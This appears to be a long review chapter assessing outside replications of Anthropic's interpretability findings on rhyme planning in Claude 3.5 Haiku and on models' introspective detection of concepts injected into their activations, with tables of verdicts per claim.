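Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Its second line ended in "a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise.

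The graph for "rabbit" suggested that Haiku had planned its rhyme. Features for the sound of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line. To test this, the researchers turned the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and turned a "green" feature from another poem up. They tried this at one token after another, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line, as one would expect if Haiku had been choosing those words to lead to the rhyme.

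The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the CLT had no feature for the planned word or Haiku did not plan. A model could often follow plans that somebody else inserts and still rarely make its own, so the 70% figure does not measure how often Haiku plans.

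Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits the claim into three parts that can fail separately:

1. Steering works at only one position in the text.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first part alone is compatible with improvisation, because if a model chose its rhyme at the last moment, steering might also work at only one position, just before the final word. Two other studies add a further part, that the model adapts the rest of the line to the coming rhyme. They call this backward planning, and they call the early choice of the rhyme forward planning.

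### Changing the rhyme in larger open-weight models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. They took ten rhyme sounds and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To move a poem from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged the activations at one token over 85 lines of each type and added

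$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ick}}\right)$$

to the activation at the same token of a new poem. The token was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models that rhymed worst, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word.

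The result for the last word does not settle whether the models plan, because adding the vector to "brick" may only make later layers process the word as if it ended in "-ain". A model that improvises could then attend back to "brick" when it needs a rhyme and use the wrong sound. The line break is better evidence because it has no sound of its own, so a model that stores the rhyme there has already moved the information forward.

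In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the next step to two attention heads. Patching these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect in four couplets. Both heads attend to the last word as well as to the line break. Gemma 3 27B could still plan its rhyme when attention to either one of these tokens was blocked, but it performed poorly when both were blocked. So even in the open-weight models that most resemble Haiku, the rhyme is available at two places, the last word and the line break.

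Lindsey and colleagues found only one such place in Haiku, but they steered with features for whole words. A vector for a rhyme sound might also have worked at "grab it". Whole words were much harder to control in the open-weight models. Maar and colleagues steered at the line break towards either "light" or "night", which both rhymed with the first line. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The original task was harder still, because "green" rhymed with hardly any of the poems Anthropic's researchers put it into.

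### Whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model complete them again. "And stood for years, enduring every" should lead to "trick" more often than chance if the model was planning an "-ick" rhyme when it wrote the line. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, and they did the same with a new sound when the researchers had steered them towards it. In one example of how steering can change the wording, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" by writing that the bird was soaring "where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

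Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer, although Jacopin describes the transcoders as cross-layer. Ameisen is at Anthropic and worked on the original study.

The first test involved a much simpler kind of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Features for "accountant" were already active at that point. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and on examples where a model had failed, raising them to five times their normal values made it more likely. Raising randomly chosen features did not have this effect. The models therefore sometimes prepare for a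 later word, at least when it comes right after the next one.

The evidence from couplets was weaker. The largest model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of first lines. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7 at the end of the first line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets their definition of forward planning, in which something in the model at an earlier token causes a particular later word or concept.

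The test for backward planning compared two versions of the second line, one the model wrote normally and one it wrote under steering, both with the last word removed. With the steering still on, the model was equally likely to finish either version with the new rhyme, so the steered wording evidently did not help set up that rhyme. The graphs suggest how the models rhyme without a plan, by something close to improvisation. Near the end of the second line, certain features make the model attend to the end of the first, which brings the rhyme sound forward.

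Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of model alone cannot explain their different results. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so any rhyme that reappeared had to come from the wording of the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering towards the new rhyme, which gave the model a direct cue in both versions and could have hidden a small contribution from the wording. A model can also pass Maar and colleagues' test with very little backward planning. It will pass if it decides on "night" three words early and writes "in the night", and Hanna and Ameisen found features for such short phrases in a minority of couplets. These models most likely prepare the last few words of a line but seldom the whole line.

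### Jacopin's tests of small models

Jacopin stayed closest to the original experiment on steering by position, but used models with only 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and ran everything on one consumer graphics card. Jacopin tested five pairings of a model with a CLT, two of them on two rhyme sounds each, for a total of seven set-ups. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. At every token in turn, Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for another word, at eight strengths.

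| Model | Features in the CLT | Best strength | Highest probability of the injected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | 25 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 25 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, two rhyme sounds | 20,000 per layer | 1 and 10 | below 0.00001 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, two rhyme sounds | 20,000 per layer | 5 and 2.5 | below 0.00001 |

In every set-up, steering worked at just one position, as in Haiku. But in six of the seven, that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the missing rhyme, and in the seventh it was the token before that. Steering at the line breaks had no effect. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected feature from earlier work on Gemma and Llama. Steering had a detectable effect in 247 of them, meaning the best position did more than ten times as well as the typical one. In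 all 247, the best position was the last token. These results are weaker evidence than 247 independent tests would be, because the combinations share four prompts per transcoder.

A reviewer objected that this position might be the best place to inject any word. Jacopin tested this by injecting random features, and most of them also had their greatest effect at the last token. In Gemma, however, no random feature raised the probability of the word it most promoted above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the real rhyme feature. The choice of feature therefore affected the size of the effect much more than its location. A graph with a single peak, like the one for Haiku, could come from a model that does no planning. Jacopin's earlier paper had presented such graphs as a replication of the Haiku result.

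Prompts that stop just before the rhyme also leave the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment in which the prompt stopped at the line break and the model had to write the whole last line. This took 36 runs, each with 60 lines in each of four conditions:

$$36 \times 4 \times 60 = 8{,}640 \text{ lines}$$

Steering at the line break strongly affected the first word of the next line instead of the last. With Gemma's smaller CLT, the injected word "around" came first in 703 of 720 cases but usually had little effect on the rest of the line. One line began "Around the beach" and still ended in "out", the poem's own rhyme.

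On Jacopin's preregistered measure, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme sound rose from 21 to 38 of 720. Some of those lines merely repeated the injected word, "around". Among lines without that word, the count fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory, but the main result does not depend on it. If Gemma had followed the injected plan as often as Haiku, about 500 of the 720 lines would have changed their rhyme. The experiment could have detected rates as low as 1% to 6% across its four models and transcoders.

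Jacopin also looked for the plan directly, by counting active features that pointed towards the coming rhyme. Jacopin reports that these features were never more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines, but the paper's table shows that they were in three of the seven set-ups. The differences were all less than 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to suggest planning.

The earlier experiments all depend on the transcoder having the right features, but the last one does not. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the final word of the third line, which could differ in rhyme sound. Jacopin then copied the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other, and Gemma 2 2B wrote the fourth line. That line took the other poem's rhyme sound in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. This difference could easily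 be chance ($p = 0.12$), and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

This rules out a plan of any practical importance at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, at least for poems like these. The model could still have information about the rhyme before it produces the rhyming word, because the patch left the last word of the third line unchanged and the model could still attend to it. Maar and colleagues found that steering at this word worked in every model they tried, and Hanna and Ameisen's graphs for larger Qwen3 models show attention going back to the end of the line. Small models may well store the rhyme sound where it first occurred and retrieve it later.

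### Why the result is a boundary and not a refutation

Jacopin concludes that the last two parts of the claim were "not recovered", and interprets this as a boundary condition, with models below some size choosing a rhyme only when they have to write it. An earlier version of the paper stated as a finding that the models improvise, but Jacopin withdrew this after reviewers objected. Haiku is probably far larger than any model in the study. Jacopin estimates that it is 100 to 1,000 times larger, although Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Planning seems to increase with model size in the other two studies, so one would expect small models not to plan even if the claim about Haiku is true.

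The studies also searched for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that had contributed to it, while Jacopin searched each transcoder for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features naturally act just before the word appears, and this search would miss a plan in a more abstract form. In all seven set-ups, the features that Jacopin "suppressed" were already inactive at the position where steering worked, so the intervention added a push in the opposite direction rather than removing anything the model was using.

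Jacopin attributes this choice to a lack of tools for making attribution graphs with these CLTs on consumer hardware. But Hanna and colleagues had already made their Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features, apparently the one Jacopin used in part of the study. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for that model, and Jacopin's had 16 GB. Searching backwards from the rhyme in Gemma therefore looks feasible, and it would be the most useful next test of the features themselves.

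The effect of model size is hard to separate from that of transcoder quality. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 30 million features, so Anthropic had both the larger model and the larger CLT. A failure to find planning in a small model could mean that the model doesn't plan or that its CLT lacks the features that would reveal the plan. In Jacopin's study, the strength of the effect varied more than a million-fold. Jacopin attributes this to the transcoder rather than the model, but the study can't establish that, because Gemma and Llama had CLTs from one maker, the Qwen3 models had CLTs from another, and no model was tested with both. The choice of feature also matters. In Qwen3 0.6B, replacing one injected feature with another from the same CLT raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

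Patching allows a comparison without the transcoder, but only for Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rhymed too rarely on the poems the test required. Maar and colleagues also used no transcoder, and their results suggest that model size is not the whole explanation. Steering at the line break worked well in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but had no pronounced effect in Qwen3 32B. The model family evidently matters, and post-training may too. Jacopin used base models, which have no post-training, while Haiku is a post-trained assistant, and Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models tuned to follow instructions. Patching the line break in Gemma models of several sizes, before and after post-training, would separate these explanations better than testing another small model with another small CLT.

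### What the missing protocol details cost

Lindsey and colleagues do not report how strongly they steered in the rhyme experiments, although they do for other experiments in the same paper. For example, they needed six times the features' normal activation to make Haiku produce synonyms instead of antonyms. Without that figure for the rhyme experiments, Jacopin had to try eight strengths at each of 20 to 32 positions, which took 160 to 256 measurements instead of 20 to 32. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, so using a single fixed strength would have made some set-ups look much weaker than they were.

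Testing each strength took only seconds, but a success found by searching over strengths needs confirming on new poems. Even a published strength would not be enough without its unit. Hanna and Ameisen multiply a feature's existing activation, so their −3 does nothing to an inactive feature. Jacopin sets the activation to a fixed value, so a strength of 25 produces the same activation whether or not the feature was already active. The multiplier of 1.5 in Maar and colleagues' study also represents different strengths in different models, because the vectors it multiplies differ in length. Jacopin measured lengths from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B.

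The original also omits baseline probabilities for the rhyme experiment and shows the effect of position in an interactive chart instead of as numbers, so a replicator can compare the shape of the curve but not its height. Without a baseline, a ratio can make a negligible effect look large. In one of Jacopin's set-ups, steering made the injected word 157 times more likely, but its probability was still below 0.00001.

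It is unclear how the 70% figure was scored. Lindsey and colleagues define success as a line that ends with the injected word, but among their sample successes, a line from the "rabbit" injection ends in "a timid hare". Either the table includes that line only because "green" had worked on the same poem, or they accepted a word with a similar meaning. Anyone trying to match 70% would need to know which. Anthropic could settle all of this without giving anyone access to Claude's weights, by publishing the strengths, the baselines, the 25 poems and the lines that Haiku wrote.

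### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out the state before the capital | Reproduced | Researchers found the step and steered it in Gemma 2 2B and, with plain neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B |
| The language of an answer has its own features | Reproduced in part | Switching off "Spanish" features in Gemma 2 2B produced English, but on one prompt and without a swap to a chosen language |
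| CLTs recover the mechanism behind a behaviour | Reproduced in part | In GPT-2 Small, the features promoted later years but depended less on the start year than the known neurons |
| The rhyme can be changed before the line begins | Extended | Steering at the end of the first line worked in 23 models, and a similar method worked for answers to questions |
| Steering works at only one position | Reproduced in part | It did in small models, but just before the rhyme, where random features also had most effect |
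| That position is the line break | Reproduced in part | The line break worked in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, though so did the word before it; it had no effect on the rhyme in models up to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Features for the planned word are active at the line break | Not recovered | Jacopin found no such features in small models; steering between "light" and "night" in Gemma 3 27B is only indirect evidence for them |
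| The model writes the line towards its rhyme | Reproduced in part | The wording pointed to the rhyme more often than chance in 23 models, but Qwen3 models showed little planning beyond short phrases |
| An injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | Not recovered | Small models put the word at the start of the line, and nobody has matched the rate in a larger one |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku itself plans its rhymes | Untested | Outsiders have neither the model nor its CLT |

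## Testing whether models notice concepts placed in their activations

Circuit tracing lets researchers examine a model from outside, while *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examines whether Claude can report on its own activations. If it could do so reliably, a company might learn about a model's hidden reasoning by asking the model. Anthropic first published the study on its website in October 2025, and by December outsiders were testing it on open-weight models.

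### Lindsey's experiment

A model's descriptions of its own thoughts are poor evidence that it can observe them, because its training data is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey therefore put a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it.

To get a vector for a word $c$, such as "bread", he recorded the activation $a_c$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a set $W$ of other words:

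$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} a_w$$

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. While the model processed this question and generated its answer, Lindsey added $\alpha v_c$ to the residual stream at one layer.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. A successful answer had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, name the right concept, and stay coherent. The order matters because a model that has already written about the concept may be detecting it just by reading its own output. In one failed trial, the model wrote that it noticed nothing, then that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

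Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, meeting all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey found this setting by searching, so 20% is a best case. None of the production Claude models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The models often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones made their output incoherent or dominated by the concept.

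Lindsey also ran several controls. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". When he told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, so it was probably not claiming a detection just to bring up the concept. Random vectors worked less well, and the model noticed only 9 of 100 even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although a reversed "bread" vector has no obvious meaning. This was an early hint that noticing an injection may not depend on what the vector represents.

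### The full standard on Llama 3.1 405B

The strictest outside attempt applied all four criteria to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model that anyone can download. An independent researcher tested two concepts, love and all-caps text, at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, running 20 trials of each combination:

$$2 \times 5 \times 2 \times 20 = 400$$

None of the 400 trials met the standard, and there were no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. At lower strengths, Llama wrote normally but did not mention the concept. At higher strengths, it named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as repeating the word "caps" dozens of times. Opus can name the concept and still write coherently within a range of strengths. The researcher found no such range in Llama and tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training.

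This result is weaker evidence than 400 trials would normally provide, because the trials covered only two concepts. Even if the model could always detect a fifth of concepts, it would quite likely detect neither of these two, for the reason given earlier. The researcher also had to compress the weights to 8 bits per parameter to afford the hardware, which may have changed how the model responds to an added vector.

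The choice of layer was probably a bigger problem. The main runs used layer 84 of 126, to match the relative depth that worked in Claude, and further checks used layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model at eight layers from 20 to 90. The model named the right concept in 12.9% of usable answers when they injected it at layer 30, but in 0.7% at layer 80. At the lower rate, 400 trials would produce fewer than three successes on average, even if every answer were coherent. The researcher had therefore tested layers where Llama hardly shows the effect. Replicators should test layers throughout a new model rather than assume that the best relative depth carries over.

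### Detecting an injection without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and also tested Qwen3-235B. They scored detection and identification separately. At each model's best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of usable answers and named the right concept in 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when none was injected, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

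These percentages are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. They exclude incoherent answers, which Lindsey counts as failures, and the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, was told to be lenient about whether the concept was right.

When Qwen detected an injected concept but named the wrong one, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models could partly identify the concept, we would expect injecting "bread" to produce related wrong answers like "flour". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects a disturbance but not its content. Correct answers would then occur because the injected vector is still pushing the model to talk about the concept.

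Two further experiments support this. When injection ended before Qwen began its answer, Qwen claimed detection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less if the vector had been injected at middle or late layers. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, the right word appeared after about 43 words on average, while "apple" and other wrong guesses usually appeared after about 12. For open-weight models, it therefore makes sense to treat Lindsey's finding as two separate effects.

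### A signal that fades before the output

A model might register an injection and still answer "no". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested for this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added the vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection, so the model could learn about the injection only from what it had stored about the earlier text. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of sampling answers.

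When the prompt only described the experiment, injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%, which an ordinary replication would have recorded as a null result. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The "yes" signal was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and dropped sharply in the last two or three, so the model evidently carries information that doesn't appear in its answer. Nobody has established why the signal fades. One explanation they suggest is that post-training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities.

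The activations also contained information about the concept itself. Given a numbered list of nine concepts, the readout at layer 62 identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases but never "cats" or "bread". In the best of 24 prompt conditions, the readout contained 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. Lederman and Mahowald point out that traces of the vector can persist without the model recognising them, so this result does not necessarily conflict with content-agnostic detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

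The explanatory text in the prompt raised accuracy in Qwen but lowered it in Llama 3.3 70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%. A replicator who tries only one prompt could easily miss the ability or overestimate it.

### A proposed mechanism

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also looked for the components responsible for noticing these concepts. Lindsey co-authored the paper, and the work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, but it used open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 27B.

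In their account, certain features in Gemma, which they call gates, promote "no" as the default answer. An injection activates a very large number of weaker features, called evidence carriers, which together suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". In runs with an injection, resetting the gates to their values without one reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary one produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials, so the gates are important but not the whole mechanism.

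Gemma can also detect injected concepts much more often than it does by default. When Macar and colleagues removed a previously discovered direction in activation space that makes models refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector to the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false positives. An unmodified model's failure to report an injection is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't register one, although training the model to report injections may also teach it something new.

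### Whether the models are only saying "yes"

Adding any vector to a model's activations might make it more likely to answer "yes", regardless of the question. Victor Godet raised this concern after finding similar shifts toward "yes" on the injection question and on unrelated questions in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the scores of "YES" and "NO" and counted a detection whenever injection moved the difference towards "YES". By this measure, Llama was right up to 97.3% of the time. But the same injections moved the answer to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater by almost exactly the same amount. At the most successful setting the shifts were 3.19 and 3.22, and across 40 settings their correlation was 0.999. The apparent detection was entirely a general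 shift towards "yes". Llama would not usually even have said "yes", because its score difference without injection was −3.96:

$$-3.96 + 3.19 = -0.77$$

On average, it still preferred "no".

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, reports a correlation of 0.999 in a similar test but interprets it as evidence against a bias. The earlier interpretation is correct, because a bias would move both answers together, whereas real detection should move only the answer about the injection.

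This explanation works less well for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald asked their two models 20 unrelated questions under injection and found almost no increase in "yes" answers for most of them. One exception was a question about whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, which it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. On questions that closely resembled the original prompt, Qwen at one of its best settings reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of answers, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates are below those for injected thoughts at the same layers, but they suggest that some detections come from a bias specific to this kind of prompt.

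The most informative control asked the model whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. The model has no evidence about this, so it should say "no". At many layers it said "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself. At some early layers it did so much less often, and in an earlier version of their paper Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate was similarly low, so the length seems to have caused the gap. With a short prompt, Qwen said "yes" about the other model much more often, though in many cases still less often than about itself. Lederman and Mahowald now have less confidence in direct access but have not ruled it out.

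Macar and colleagues offer evidence against the simplest form of bias, in which some vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors produced detections in both directions 23.3% of the time. This bias alone could not make both a vector and its reverse produce detections.

### Asking where the injection was

A question without a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had the injection. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in the first few layers. So the same model that failed the yes-or-no test could use information about the injection when the question required it.

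*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later used a stricter test, in which the model chose between ten positions and "none". Only its first word was scored, so no judge was needed. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right position 44% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, for the concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance. The labels made a large difference. When they were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

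Zou and colleagues traced the behaviour to two groups of attention heads, one affecting whether the model reports a position and the other affecting which position it reports. They call the first group gates. Macar and colleagues use the same term for different components in Gemma 3 27B, where they found that no single attention head mattered much. The two studies used different tasks, so neither replicates the other's circuit.

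Finding where a concept was injected may require very little of a model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to identify which of nine sentences contained an injection. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model itself 89.6%. But the probe was also right 37.2% of the time in the same network before any training, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Strong injections leave a trace that even random weights pass on. A model could pass the test by learning to use this trace, yet be unable to report anything else about its computation.

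### Whether any odd state would do

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest that models report an injection whenever something seems unusual. Lindsey's experiment cannot test this because the model's state was unusual only when he had injected something. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

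Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern of some detections and very few false positives. But both also often reported an injected thought after the unusual prompt. When Singh and colleagues let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. The reports are evidently not specific to tampering.

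In a related test, Lindsey had injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence. The model could name the "thought" and still copy the sentence correctly, so it did not simply mistake the concept for part of the text. That doesn't answer Singh and colleagues, since a model can distinguish the concept from the text and still be unable to tell what made its state unusual. The ideal follow-up would be to run their three-way test on Opus 4.1, which only Anthropic could do.

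Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on that state, does so without passing through the model's own output, and comes from an internal representation of the state. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the last requirement. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever an activation was too large, without representing the state as such. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly can itself count as introspection. There is fairly good evidence that models have access to their internal states in this weaker sense, because the experiments change only the activations and keep the text the same. Nobody has yet shown that a model's reports come from a representation of its own state.

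| Explanation | Most relevant control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general bias towards "yes" | Unrelated questions | Explains everything in Llama 3.1 8B, but little in Opus 4.1 or the two largest open models |
| A bias towards strange claims about minds | Questions about hands, a cow or another model | Explains some detections, and at many layers perhaps most |
| A reaction to anything unusual | A prompt that claims an obsession | Fits the results in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B |
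| Use of information about an internal change | Finding the altered position in unchanged text | Supported in several small models |

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported that eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters could not tell real changes from sham ones when asked whether something had altered their computation. They scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment zeroed, scaled or replaced activations, or added noise to them, so it is not a direct replication of concept injection.

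Ferrara checked that the test could have worked. A model trained to report changes to its activations classified all 200 test trials correctly, and a linear probe found the information in the activations of two ordinary models. But Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, which gives a score of exactly 0.5 whatever the model represents. Its stated confidence was lower after a real change and scored 0.647.

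*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports much the same result for vectors representing pain. The injected state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it. But the model did not report the state more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

For several models, one measure finds nothing or very little while another finds a clear effect:

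| Model | Measure that found little | Measure that found more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 400 trials met all four criteria | It claimed detection in up to 31.7% of usable answers |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | The probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3% | A strong "yes" signal appeared a few layers before the output |
| Gemma 3 27B | It detected and named the concept in 4.6% of trials | Without the refusal direction, it detected an injection in 63.8% |
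| Llama 3.1 8B | It favoured "yes" no more than for unrelated questions | It found the altered sentence up to 88% of the time |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Its yes-or-no answer never changed | Its stated confidence fell after a real change |

The strict measure suits anyone who wants to rely on what a model tells its users, because a signal that disappears before the output is useless to them. Finding out whether steering can go unnoticed by a model also requires looking at the activations. Neither result can replace the other in judging Lindsey's 20%, which refers to sampled answers that meet all four criteria.

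### Model size or Anthropic's post-training

Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested, but they may also have had better post-training for this task. Among the other Claude models, performance did not closely follow capability. No base model he tested detected injections more often than it gave false positives, so he concluded that post-training is essential to strong performance.

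Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, false detections were more common than true ones. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the rate of true detections was 9.8 percentage points higher than the rate of false ones. Detection therefore requires neither Anthropic's post-training nor hundreds of billions of parameters. But OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials, so something else must explain the much higher rate in Opus.

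Rubin and colleagues show that the role of post-training also depends on the task. The OLMo base model they tested found the altered sentence without post-training, at least with strong injections at the first layer. When they injected at layer 6 instead, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Post-training may matter mainly for answering "no" when nothing has been injected.

To measure the effect of size, researchers would need models of several sizes with the same post-training. They would need to search for the best layer and strength in each model separately, then test each one on new concepts. To measure the effect of post-training, they would need to post-train one base model in several ways. Anthropic already has variants of Claude that share a base model but have different post-training, and it could add one trained with a public recipe. Outsiders could train a large open base model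 to have a character like Claude's. If that model met all four criteria in about 20% of trials, Opus's size would not be the explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what to imitate.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models report injections more often than they give false alarms | Reproduced | Several open-weight models with 27 billion parameters or more did so |
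| They can name the injected concept | Reproduced in part | The largest open models were sometimes right, but most of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" |
| About 20% of trials meet all four criteria | Not recovered | Llama 3.1 405B had none in 400, but with two concepts and at unpromising layers |
| A general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result | Reproduced in part | The control held in large open models but failed in Llama 3.1 8B, and similar strange questions also drew "yes" |
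| Injection works best about two thirds of the way through | Reproduced in part | Gemma 3 27B did best at layer 37 of 62, but Llama 3.1 405B at layer 30 of 126 |
| Post-training is essential | Reproduced in part | Base versions of Gemma and OLMo failed the yes-or-no test, but an OLMo base model could locate injections |
| The model represents its own state as such | Not recovered | Open models could not tell an injection from an odd prompt, which leaves simpler explanations open |
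| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 notice injected concepts | Untested | Outsiders cannot add vectors to either model's activations |

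## Testing the methods that put activations into words

Asking a model about its own activations works only if the model can and will answer. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that translate activations directly. The Jacobian lens (July) turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs, May) turn it into a few paragraphs of text. Researchers outside Anthropic have tested both on open-weight models. Readers can nearly always find something in such output that seems to fit, so a few striking examples prove little.

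### How the Jacobian lens works

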